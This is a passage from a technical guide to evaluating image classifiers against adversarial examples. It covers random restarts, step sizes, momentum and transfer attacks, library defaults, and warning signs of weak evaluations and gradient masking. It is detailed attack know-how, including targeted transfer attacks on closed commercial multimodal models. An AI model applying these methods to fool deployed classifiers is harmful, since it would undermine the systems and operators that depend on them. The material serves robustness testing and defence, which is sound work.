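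The formula also limits what an evaluator can conclude when every start fails. If p were 14%, all of 20 starts would still fail about one time in twenty. Ruling out a p as low as 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 failed starts.

Across a test set, the benefit of restarts depends on how p varies between images. Suppose one run fools the model on 10% of images. If every run fools it on the same 10%, restarts add nothing. If each run instead has a 10% chance of fooling it on each image, 20 starts would fool it on about 88% of them. With 10,000 images, the model's accuracy in the second case would have a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points between runs. Similar accuracy across random seeds therefore doesn't show that restarts are useless. The evaluator has to check whether the runs succeed on the same images.

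### Restarts and extra steps on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues varied the number of steps and the number of starts on their adversarially trained MNIST network, which classified 98.8% of clean images correctly. The third column gives the number of gradient computations per image, which is steps times starts.

| Steps | Starts | Gradient computations | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
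| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Extending a single run from 40 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and took 60 more gradient computations. Going from one start to 20 lowered it by 2.8 points and took 760 more. Per gradient computation, the extra steps lowered accuracy about six times as much as the extra starts. Making both changes lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, close to the sum of the separate effects, so restarts still helped when runs were longer.

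A program can reduce computation by restarting the attack only on images where every earlier run failed. This saves little on a robust network like this one, where the first run fails on more than 90% of images.

An evaluator can also stop runs that cannot succeed. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) observe that PGD with a fixed step size will repeat the same cycle forever once it returns to an image it has already visited. Their program stores a short code for each image it visits and stops when one recurs. On several ImageNet models, this often cut the number of steps by a factor of ten without changing the measured robust accuracy. A cycle proves only that the current run will fail, so an evaluator could use the saved steps for a new random start.

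### The argument that more starts find nothing much better

The tightly clustered losses from 100,000 random starts, described earlier, came from five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Based on these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher losses than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They accepted that isolated higher maxima may exist, but argued that gradient-based methods would struggle to find them.

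The evidence is strong for those ten images, because if even 0.003% of starts led to a much higher peak, 100,000 starts would almost certainly have included one. But ten images are too few to reveal much about rare cases. In the MNIST table, 20 starts of 40 steps fooled the network on an additional 2.8% of the test images compared with one start. Five randomly chosen images would include none from a group that size about 87% of the time.

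Attack runs that end with similar losses can differ in whether the model misclassifies the input, so a restart that raises the loss only slightly can still turn a failed attack into a successful one.

### Logit pairing: a defence that restarts exposed

The losses don't cluster on every network. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed training networks to give similar class scores, or logits, to pairs of images. Adversarial logit pairing matches a clean image with its adversarial version, while clean logit pairing matches two clean images and takes much less computation. They reported that adversarial pairing raised accuracy under white-box PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. They found clean pairing competitive with adversarial training on two datasets, and also proposed logit squeezing, which penalises large scores.

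In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested these defences with better step settings and many more starts. They trained the clean-pairing and squeezing networks themselves because the originals were not public. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images with ε = 76.5 on the 0 to 255 scale (0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale).

| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55, 1 start | 200 steps of 50, 1 start | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
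|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

On the logit-squeezing network, the new step settings lowered accuracy by 31.6 points and the restarts lowered it by another 34. The same restarts lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 4.7 points. The strongest attack used two million gradient computations per image, 50,000 times as many as the weakest.

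Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on individual images for the clean-pairing network. On some images, only a few starts reached a loss of 2.3, above which an error is certain. Their plots of the loss around an image show many local peaks, so a typical run ends on a low one. When only a few starts succeed, p is small but not zero, so thousands of starts can succeed where 20 would probably fail.

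On CIFAR-10 with ε = 16, the stronger attack also reversed the ranking of two networks. With ten steps of 2 and one start, the logit-squeezing network had 27.0% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 16.0%. With 400 steps of 4 and one start, the accuracies were 7.0% and 7.6%, and 100 starts lowered these to 1.7% and 6.7%. Most of the logit-squeezing network's apparent robustness came from the first attack using too few steps that were too small, and restarts removed much of the rest.

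### Restarts on adversarially trained networks

On more recent adversarially trained networks, restarts of ordinary PGD change the result much less. *MemLoss* (2025) reports that a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, attacked by 40-step PGD with a limit of 8/255, had an accuracy of 52.23% with one start, 51.94% with five, 51.86% with ten and 51.82% with 20. The first four extra starts caused most of the drop. A single run of 1,000 steps took more computation than the 20 short runs but lowered accuracy only to 52.10%, so restarts were more effective than extra steps here, unlike on MNIST.

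Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, found even smaller effects with 100-step PGD on networks trained by a standard method. Using ten random starts instead of one left accuracy at 53.92% on CIFAR-10 and lowered it from 31.28% to 31.11% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

*MemLoss* interprets its small drops as evidence that the attack is close to its full strength and that the network has no gradient masking. But the paper's other results show that the gains from restarts can level off while some adversarial examples are still undiscovered. Its main CIFAR-10 network, trained for longer than the one in the restart test, had 52.97% accuracy under 40-step PGD with five starts but 49.79% under AutoAttack.

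The ranking of two older training methods, MART and TRADES, also depended on the attack. Under five-start PGD, MART scored 52.71% and TRADES 51.72%, but under AutoAttack, MART scored 47.22% and TRADES 48.84%. Restarting PGD changes only its starting point, so more starts will rarely find an adversarial example that PGD's objective or step rule makes hard to reach from almost everywhere in the ball.

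### Spreading the starts by their effect on the model

Restarts are also much less useful when the model's output is nearly the same at every starting point. This is especially likely after adversarial training, which makes a network's output steadier under small changes to the input.

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, choose starts that produce different outputs. For each restart, their method works as follows:

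1. Draw a random point in the norm ball, as in ordinary PGD.
2. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class.
3. Take two sign steps of size ε that raise the weighted sum of the class scores, with projection after each step.
4. Run PGD from the resulting image.

If the weights are large and positive for "ship" and negative for "cat", the first two steps change the image to raise its ship score and lower its cat score. The next restart draws new weights and moves the scores in another direction. The two extra steps add 10% to the computation of a 20-step run.

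Tashiro and colleagues measured how far apart the starts were on 100 CIFAR-10 images, using an adversarially trained ResNet-18. In the space of class scores, two ordinary random starts were 0.376 apart on average, while two of their diversified starts were 6.406 apart. The gradients at two ordinary starts also pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.900 (1 means identical directions), compared with 0.672 for diversified starts.

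They then attacked six published CIFAR-10 defences at 8/255, using 20 steps per run and the score difference as the objective:

| Defence | 1 ordinary start | 20 ordinary starts | 20 diversified starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised adversarial training | 62.63% | 61.93% | 57.43% |
| Robust self-training | 61.17% | 60.77% | 59.93% |
| Feature scattering | 59.69% | 56.49% | 39.52% |
| Metric learning | 50.57% | 49.91% | 47.64% |
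| Free adversarial training | 47.19% | 46.39% | 44.20% |
| YOPO | 47.70% | 47.07% | 45.09% |

Ordinary restarts lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points, and diversified starts lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17 points. Feature scattering lost the most accuracy in both comparisons, so a drop of several points from ordinary restarts is a warning that a better search may lower accuracy much further. A small drop is less informative, since unsupervised adversarial training lost only 0.7 points with ordinary restarts but another 4.5 with diversified starts.

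The gains were smaller on the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained. With 20 starts, diversification lowered accuracy from 90.31% to 90.06% on MNIST and from 46.03% to 44.32% on CIFAR-10. On the ResNet-18, a single diversified run fooled the network less often than a single ordinary run, and diversification did better than ordinary PGD only with more restarts.

### Models whose predictions are random

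Keeping the worst result for each image assumes that the attack caused the error. Some defences add random noise every time they classify an image, so they can be wrong on one attempt and right on the next. If such a model classifies a clean image correctly with probability q, it does so N times in a row with probability q^N. At q = 99%, it classifies the same unchanged image correctly on all of 20 attempts only 82% of the time, and on all of 100 attempts only 37% of the time.

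In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attacks on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Robust accuracy fell as they allowed more attempts, even with 100 copies per vote. When they fixed the random seed so that every attempt used the same noise, repetition had no effect.

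Addepalli and colleagues also used one fixed set of noise vectors throughout when they restarted PGD against their own randomised classifier. Ten starts lowered its accuracy only from 54.61% to 54.57%.

The lower accuracy from repeated attempts is a real weakness if an attacker can submit the same image many times, but it doesn't show that the restarts found better adversarial examples. An evaluator can separate the two effects by classifying each clean image as many times as the attack does and counting the errors.

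Fixing the noise can also make the model easier to attack, because the attacker can then fit the image to that particular noise. Lucas and colleagues tested a defence that adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model before classification. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise each time, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns and 67% with a single pattern. Robust accuracy measured with fixed noise therefore applies to the fixed version of the model, and the randomised version may do better against an attacker who gets only one attempt.

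## Using the attack on a model whose gradients are not available

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial images on one network, the source, and tries them on another, the target. The attack that best fools the source isn't always the one that transfers best. In early ImageNet tests, I-FGSM fooled the source almost every time but usually transferred less well than FGSM, which takes one step.

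### Why a better search can transfer less well

The two-pixel example from the section on step size shows how this can happen. With ε = 8, the source model's loss rises by

0.14δ₁ + 0.08δ₂ − 0.05δ₁δ₂.

Suppose the target's loss has the same first two terms as the source's but not the last one. The table gives the change in each model's loss when the attacker computes the image on the source model.

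| Attack | Final change | Source loss | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (8, 8) | −1.44 | +1.76 |
| BIM, 12 steps of 1 | (8, −8) | +3.68 | +0.48 |

FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, which is the same for both models. BIM also responds to the interaction between the two pixel values in the source's loss, so it lowers the second value. This helps the attack on the source but loses most of the possible gain on the target. If the target's loss had the same interaction, BIM would do better than FGSM on both models.

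Dong and colleagues explain their transfer results in a similar way. Different networks learn similar but not identical boundaries between classes, so an iterative attack can end in a small region where only the source network misclassifies the input. The paper describes this as overfitting to the source network.

### FGSM against I-FGSM

Dong and colleagues compared the two attacks on ImageNet at ε = 16, using the version of I-FGSM described earlier (ten steps of 1.6). The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified when Inception v3 was the source. The last row shows their own attack, which adds momentum to I-FGSM.

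| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Dong and colleagues repeated the test with three other source networks and also tried the images on three adversarially trained networks. FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM in 22 of the 24 combinations of source and target. The target in both exceptions was Inception v3. In one, I-FGSM images computed on Inception v4 fooled Inception v3 in 35.8% of cases, compared with 32.7% for FGSM. As the number of steps rose from 1 to 10, I-FGSM's success rate on other networks gradually fell.

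Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that multi-step attacks transfer less well than single-step ones. According to Tramèr and colleagues, they concluded that their adversarially trained Inception v3, which resisted single-step attacks, should also resist attackers without access to its gradients. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by computing five kinds of attack, including FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD, on other networks. The strongest of these transfer attacks gave the network an error rate of 40.8%, compared with 26.6% for a white-box single-step attack. Multi-step attacks did transfer poorly, but the network was still vulnerable to single-step attacks computed on other networks, and FGSM transferred best of the five.

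Some of FGSM's advantage in these comparisons may come from making a larger change. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full ε, while I-FGSM with steps of ε/T leaves many values well inside the box. The same problem affects *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), which computed attacks on a neural network for malware detection and tried them on a random forest, a model that has no useful gradients. FGSM did better at every perturbation limit, with a best success rate of 52.89% compared with 45.19% for PGD, but PGD's changes were 21.4% smaller on average.

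FGSM's lead was also less consistent under an L2 limit. In Dong and colleagues' L2 tests, the multi-step attack transferred better in six of the 12 combinations of ordinarily trained networks.

### What momentum changes

I-FGSM chooses each step from the current gradient alone. The momentum version keeps a running total v of the gradients, starting from zero, and follows its sign:

vₜ₊₁ = μvₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁,

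xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(vₜ₊₁).

The L1 norm in the first formula is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Dividing by it prevents a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ determines how much the earlier gradients count. With μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM, and with μ = 1 it gives all the scaled gradients equal weight. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2, and the attack transferred best at around 1.

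Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 3, 2, −1 and −1 over four steps, in arbitrary units. I-FGSM moves the value up twice and down twice, so it ends where it began. With momentum and μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 5, 4 and 3. These are all positive, so the value moves up at every step and, with steps of 1.6, ends 6.4 above where it began.

Adding momentum to I-FGSM more than doubled its success rate on Inception v4, from 22.8% to 48.8%. Dong and colleagues found that with momentum, successive steps pointed in more similar directions, which may help the attack pass through regions where only the source model is fooled. They also suggest that steadier steps produce a larger total change, which may also improve transfer. Tao and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance to measure how far each attack's images departed from ordinary ones, with a lower score meaning a closer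 match. At the same limit of 8/255, I-FGSM scored 11.7 and the momentum version 30.3, so the better transfer came with a more noticeable change to the images.

### Attacking several source models together

If I-FGSM transfers poorly because it fits details of one network, attacking several networks at once should improve its transfer more than FGSM's. Dong and colleagues tested this by averaging the class scores of three networks and attacking the combination. They then tried the resulting images on a fourth network, again with ε = 16 and ten steps for the iterative attacks.

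| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

With three source networks, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM to every target. A larger perturbation cannot explain this, because FGSM already moves each pixel value as far as the limit allows (unless its gradient is exactly zero). The result supports the overfitting explanation, since averaging the three networks reduces the influence of details that only one of them has.

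I-FGSM also beat FGSM against adversarially trained networks when Dong and colleagues used six source models and 20 steps, though by a smaller margin. On one such network, FGSM succeeded on 15.4% of images, I-FGSM on 18.6% and the momentum version of I-FGSM on 37.6%.

### Clean and random starts

A random first step made Tramèr and colleagues' single-step attack stronger on the source network but weaker on other networks. With the settings from their white-box test, the random step reduced transfer in all 20 combinations of source and target, by 0.5 to 9.7 percentage points. The table gives the target's error rate for five of these combinations.

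| Source | Target | Clean start | Random step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | Inception v3 | 43.8% | 42.6% |
| Inception v3 | Inception v4 | 39.2% | 37.2% |
| Inception v4 | Inception v3, adversarially trained | 36.3% | 31.4% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception v3 | 36.4% | 26.7% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception v4 | 31.1% | 23.2% |

These rates include images that the target misclassifies without any attack. The adversarially trained Inception v3 gets 22.0% of clean images wrong, so the attack added 14.3 percentage points of error without the random step and 9.4 with it.

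The drop was largest when the source model was adversarially trained, the same case in which the random step had helped most in the white-box test. But on average this attack changes the input only half as much as FGSM does, whereas PGD takes many gradient steps after its random start and can get much closer to the perturbation limit.

In a closer comparison from 2025, Tao and colleagues computed I-FGSM and PGD on a ResNet-34 with the same limit of 8/255 and the same ten steps of ε/10. The adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images fooled Inception v3 20.6% of the time with I-FGSM's clean start and 20.5% with PGD's random start. On five other targets, the gap was at most 1.3 percentage points, and the clean start did better on three of them. The paper reports a gap of 4.3 points on a DenseNet-121, but elsewhere it lists some of that network's figures under another network's name.

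Even this test slightly disadvantages the random start, because the steps can move the input by at most ε in total. Any effect of the start was smaller than the effect of momentum, which raised success on Inception v3 to 36.8%. Auto-PGD and AutoAttack reached only 20.8% and 20.7%, so their advantages as white-box tests did not carry over to transfer attacks.

### How many steps, and how large

Some later studies found that more steps improve transfer, up to a point. In *LGV* (2022), I-FGSM images made on one ordinary source model transferred best to all eight target models after about 50 steps. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) found that the success of most transfer attacks rose with the number of steps and levelled off at around 20 to 30.

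Dong and colleagues tested at most ten steps, and they used a smaller step size when they used more steps. If an evaluator keeps the step size α fixed instead, adding steps also increases how far the attack can travel, which can raise the success rate by itself. A curve of success against the number of steps is therefore hard to interpret without the step size.

However, *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) found that, on models that process sound and video, I-FGSM still transferred less well as the number of steps grew. Momentum reduced the decline but did not prevent it. I-FGSM also did not always beat FGSM on the source model. Overfitting to the source cannot explain that result, so the attack's settings may have contributed.

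The best number of steps also depends on other parts of the attack, such as whether it uses momentum. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses 200 steps for most attacks without momentum but ten for those with it, because longer runs make the momentum attacks transfer less well. According to the paper, stopping too early can underestimate how well many of the attacks without momentum transfer.

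The effect of adding steps also depends on how the target was trained. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) studied a momentum attack that randomly transforms the image before computing each gradient. Going from 10 to 50 steps raised the attack's success on undefended networks by 6.9% on average, but on defended networks success rose and then fell.

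Fewer studies vary the step size. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) tested seven iterative attacks and found that steps larger than ε/T improved transfer for several of the attacks that use momentum. The best step size and number of steps differed between attacks. Steps larger than ε/T also worked better in the 2025 tests on image detectors described earlier. None of these studies compares FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD on current image classifiers with a well-chosen step size for each, so the 2017 ranking of FGSM above I-FGSM has yet to be fairly tested on them.

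### Targeted attacks

A targeted transfer attack succeeds only if the target model assigns the image to one particular wrong class, which is much harder to achieve than an arbitrary error. Taking only one step is no advantage here. Dong and colleagues computed targeted images on six networks, with a large limit of ε = 48 and 20 steps for the iterative attacks. Inception v3, which was not among the six, assigned the intended class to 0.5% of FGSM images, 9.0% of I-FGSM images and 17.6% of images made with momentum.

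The plain attack transfers poorly from a single source model. In the contest that Kurakin and colleagues describe, one team computed ten-step targeted attacks on single networks and tried them on others. The images lowered the other networks' accuracy but almost never made them predict the chosen class.

Many more steps do not solve this problem by themselves. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports targeted success on Inception v3 for images computed on a ResNet-50:

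| Attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| With random resizing | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| With other images mixed in (Admix) | 1.4% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| Admix, with reverse perturbations after step 100 | 1.4% | 5.7% | 18.5% | 19.6% |

A reverse perturbation is a small change, chosen to weaken the attack, that the attacker applies before computing each gradient. The search then favours images that still fool the model after such a change. This method and the random transformations make it harder for the attack to rely on fine details of the source model. The additional steps help only when combined with these methods.

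Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) say in *SoK*, a survey with experiments, that the usual choices of 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 40 for targeted ones are arbitrary. In their targeted tests on a DenseNet-201, running a version of I-FGSM with momentum and random resizing for longer raised its success rate from below 20% to nearly 80%. They recommend running attacks until success on the target levels off and comparing them by running time. An attack with faster steps can be worse than another after the same number of steps but better after the same running time.

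Recent results for commercial models also favour long runs. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested its own targeted attack on six models that accept images and text, using 100 pairs of images for each. Average success was 69.5% with 100 steps and 85.5% with 300, but no higher with 400 (82.5%) or 500 (84.5%).

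An attacker who cannot test images on the target has difficulty choosing when to stop. Suya and colleagues found that their attacks fooled the source models almost immediately, long before success on the target stopped rising. Waiting for the source's loss to level off is also unreliable. In an untargeted test on an adversarially trained Inception v3, success peaked at about ten steps, but the loss on the source kept rising.

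### Why clean starts and small steps remain common

Most transfer papers still start at the original image and set α = ε/T, as Dong and colleagues did for both I-FGSM and its momentum version. Many later attacks modify one of these two methods, and keeping the same settings makes it easier to attribute an improvement to the modification. Tao and colleagues, for example, used α = ε/10 for every attack they compared.

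A random start is also much less useful when the attacker gets no feedback from the target. A white-box attacker can run PGD from 20 random starts and keep any image that succeeds. A transfer attacker may have 20 images that all fool the source, with no way to tell which will fool the target. An evaluator who counts the attack as successful if any of the 20 images fools the target therefore assumes that the attacker can submit all of them.

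The case for α = ε/T is weaker. This step size makes clipping to the norm ball unnecessary, but clipping takes almost no compute, and larger steps transferred better in several of the tests above.

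## Checking which attack was run and whether it was strong enough

A robust accuracy "under PGD" or "under BIM" is hard to judge without the attack's settings, because descriptions differ on what separates the two attacks and software libraries use these names for attacks with different starting points and step sizes. Even an attack that matches its description can be too weak for the model being tested.

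### Random start or projection

Some descriptions distinguish BIM from PGD by the starting point. An older TensorFlow version of CleverHans has one class for both, which runs BIM if the user turns off the random start and PGD otherwise. The Foolbox 2.3 documentation, *Gradient-based attacks*, also describes BIM as PGD without a random start.

Other descriptions define PGD by its projection. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's documentation for *art.attacks.evasion* says that PGD projects the change onto the norm ball after every iteration, in addition to clipping the values to the permitted data range. BIM also clips to both the norm ball and the pixel range, and under the L-infinity norm, clipping to the ball is the same as projecting onto it. A reader who knows only that BIM "clips" could wrongly conclude that projection distinguishes PGD from BIM.

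In the source code of Torchattacks, a PyTorch library, the PGD and BIM functions enforce the limit with different calculations but reach the same result, apart from rounding. Suppose a pixel value starts at 0.98, the limit is 0.03, and a step takes the value to 1.02. The PGD function cuts the change from 0.04 to 0.03, which gives 1.01, and then clips the value to 1. The BIM function compares 1.02 with the highest value the limit allows, replaces it with 1.01, and then clips it to 1. Turning off the random start in the PGD function therefore gives BIM.

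Under the L2 norm, an attack has to rescale the whole change, so "projecting instead of clipping" distinguishes an L2 attack from an L-infinity attack. PGD and BIM both have to rescale under L2, so the phrase doesn't tell them apart.

Descriptions that define PGD by its random start are right about the usual attacks, but not every author uses the name that way. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) cites Mądry and colleagues both for a general gradient loop that starts at the original input and for PGD, which it starts at a random point. The name "PGD" alone therefore doesn't establish where an attack started.

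### What the libraries run by default

The table gives the default L-infinity settings in four libraries, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Each function makes one run per image unless the user asks for more.

| Function | Start | Limit ε | Step size α | Steps T | Maximum travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox, BIM | Original image | Set by the user | 0.2ε | 10 | 2ε |
| Foolbox, PGD | Random point | Set by the user | ε/30 | 40 | 1.33ε |
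| Torchattacks, BIM | Original image | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 2.5ε |
| Torchattacks, PGD | Random point | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 2.5ε |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, PGD (TensorFlow 2) | Original image | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | 33ε |
| CleverHans, PGD (older version) | Random point | 0.3 | 0.05 | 10 | 1.67ε |
| CleverHans, same class with the random start off (BIM) | Original image | 0.3 | 0.05 | 10 | 1.67ε |

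A function named PGD does not always use a random start. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox starts PGD at the original input by default, so its PGD with default settings is BIM. Captum and SecML-Torch (*Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd*) also leave the random start off by default.

In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a single argument, the number of random starts, controls both where the attack starts and how many times it runs. The default of 0 means one run from the original input. Changing it to 1 replaces that run with one from a random point, so it doesn't add a restart.

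Defaults can also change between versions. In Foolbox 2.3, the PGD function started at the original input, and a separate function, RandomPGD, started at a random point. Foolbox's current PGD function uses a random start, so the name "PGD" doesn't identify the attack even if a paper also names the library.

The older version also searched over the perturbation limit by default. It started from the stated ε of 0.3 and adjusted ε and the step size, keeping their ratio constant. This helps find the smallest successful change, but to measure robust accuracy at a fixed limit, an evaluator had to turn the search off or check the size of each change it returned.

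Copying example code can make a comparison unfair too. The Torchattacks examples for BIM and PGD both take ten steps, but the BIM example uses steps of 2/255 and the PGD example uses steps of 1/255, half its default. With these settings and ε = 8/255, BIM could travel at most 2.5ε and PGD only 1.25ε, although PGD needs more because of its random start.

The BIM function also accepts 0 as the number of steps and then calculates the number from the original 2016 rule. The step size stays at 2/255, so the attack still differs from the original unless the user changes the step size to 1/255.

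Stronger attacks can also vary under the same name, so results from two papers that both say "AutoAttack" can differ. According to its documentation, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's AutoAttack function runs PGD, two versions of Auto-PGD, DeepFool and Square Attack by default. It uses DeepFool where Croce and Hein's original uses FAB, and it targets specific wrong classes only if the user turns that option on.

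### Which label the attack moves away from

An untargeted attack needs a label to move away from. Torchattacks requires the user to supply this label, while CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox use the model's prediction if the user doesn't supply one.

Using the model's predictions in place of the true labels makes no difference for images that the model classifies correctly. But if the model already gets an image wrong, the attack moves the image away from the wrong class and may move it into the right one. Suppose a model misclassifies 1,500 of 10,000 clean images, and the attack accidentally corrects 10% of them. Measured accuracy under attack is then 1.5 percentage points too high. An evaluator can prevent this by supplying the true labels and counting every image that the model misclassifies without an attack as an error.

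### Are these two configurations the same attack?

To compare two configurations, a reader can convert them to the same pixel scale. If r is a step size relative to ε, then on the 0 to 255 scale

ε₂₅₅ = 255 · ε and α₂₅₅ = 255 · r · ε.

An absolute step size only needs multiplying by 255. The example below compares Foolbox's default BIM, at a limit of 8/255, with a PGD configuration that a paper might report.

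| Setting | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| Name | BIM | PGD |
| Pixel scale | 0 to 1 | 0 to 255 |
| Stated limit | 0.03137 | 8 |
| Stated step size | 0.2, relative to ε | 1.6, absolute |
| Steps | 10 | 10 |
| Start | Original image | Original image |
| Limit on the 0 to 255 scale | 8 | 8 |
| Step size on the 0 to 255 scale | 255 × 0.2 × 0.03137 = 1.6 | 1.6 |

The two are the same attack under different names if both use the L-infinity norm, the same loss and the same labels, and both return the last image. If B had a random start, they would differ, even though all the numbers would still match.

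The two step sizes match only at ε = 8. If the evaluator doubles ε to 16, A's step size doubles to 3.2 and B's stays at 1.6. A's steps can then add up to a change of 32 in a pixel value before clipping, and B's to only 16.

An absolute step size can also be too large. If a user of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lowers ε from 0.3 to 8/255 but keeps the default step of 0.1, each step is 3.2ε long, and the search visits only the ends of each pixel value's allowed range. The default step in CleverHans would be 1.6ε at the same limit, but CleverHans stops with an error if the step size exceeds ε.

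Many models also rescale pixel values before the first layer, by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. The attack must either apply its limit to the original pixel values or divide the limit by the same standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, applying an intended limit of 8/255 directly to the rescaled values allows each original pixel value to change by only 2/255.

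### Signs that the attack failed

Once the settings are clear, an evaluator can look for results that a working attack should not produce.

| Sign | What it may point to | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM lowers accuracy more than the iterative attack | Too little maximum travel, steps that jump back and forth, or gradient masking | Compare αT with ε and plot the loss at each step |
| More steps keep lowering accuracy | A run that stops too early | Add steps until accuracy levels off |
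| More restarts keep lowering accuracy | Many low peaks, or a model with random predictions | Use more varied starts and repeat the test on clean images |
| A very large ε leaves accuracy well above zero | A step size that is too small for the limit, an unsuitable objective, or gradient masking | Scale α with ε and change the objective |
| A transfer attack beats the white-box attack | Gradient masking | Change the objective or use an attack without gradients |

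An iterative attack should do at least as well as FGSM, because FGSM's image lies in the same box that the iterative attack searches. It may do worse on a few images, but if it does worse across the test set, its settings or the gradients are probably at fault. The iterative attack did worse than FGSM on Rajhans and Khawarev's phishing and intrusion detectors, and longer steps fixed the problem on the intrusion data.

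Running the attack with a very large limit can show whether it is too weak. On the 0 to 255 scale, a limit of 127.5 lets the attacker turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier has to give that grey image a single answer, which is wrong for 90% of the CIFAR-10 test set because its ten classes have equal numbers of images. True robust accuracy at this limit is therefore at most 10%, whatever the defence. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack missed adversarial examples.

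Tramèr and colleagues found a similar warning sign in the published evaluation of a generative classifier, a model that scores each class partly by how well it can reconstruct the image. Attacks with a limit of 0.5 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, did not reduce accuracy to 0%. The model combined four scoring terms and drew random numbers for each prediction, so the researchers suspected that an attack on only one term would be easier to optimise.

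The step settings alone can also cause this sign. The default BIM in Torchattacks can change a pixel value by at most 20/255, so raising ε above that without changing α or T produces identical images.

Passing any of these tests doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Accuracy can level off as the number of steps grows because every run ends at a similarly low local maximum of the loss. A failed transfer attack is also weak evidence. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, so they usually can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

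An attack can find an image that fools the model but return a later one that doesn't. IBM HEART-library's *Projected Gradient Descent*, a guide to testing models with PGD, lists this among the causes of failure. For example, an attack with a fixed step size can fool the model at step 12 and move back to a correctly classified image by step 20. The guide recommends returning the best image from the whole run, which requires no extra gradient computations.

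### A defence that hid its gradients

Tramèr and colleagues re-tested 13 published defences and found that all of them were less robust than claimed. One was k-winners-take-all, which was designed to make the model's gradients useless to an attacker. Each layer of the network passes on only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are the largest, which makes the model's output jump.

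The designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with this defence, and 13.1% for one with ordinary training. Their attacks used 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. Tramèr and colleagues noticed several problems before running anything:

- Restarts can often lower accuracy by 10% or more, so a single run was a weak test.
- The evaluation did not show how accuracy changed with the perturbation limit, which could have exposed gradient masking.
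- Some of the attacks minimise the L2 norm, so they should have been much less effective under an L-infinity limit. They often came within a few percentage points of the proper L-infinity attacks, which suggests that those attacks were not working well.

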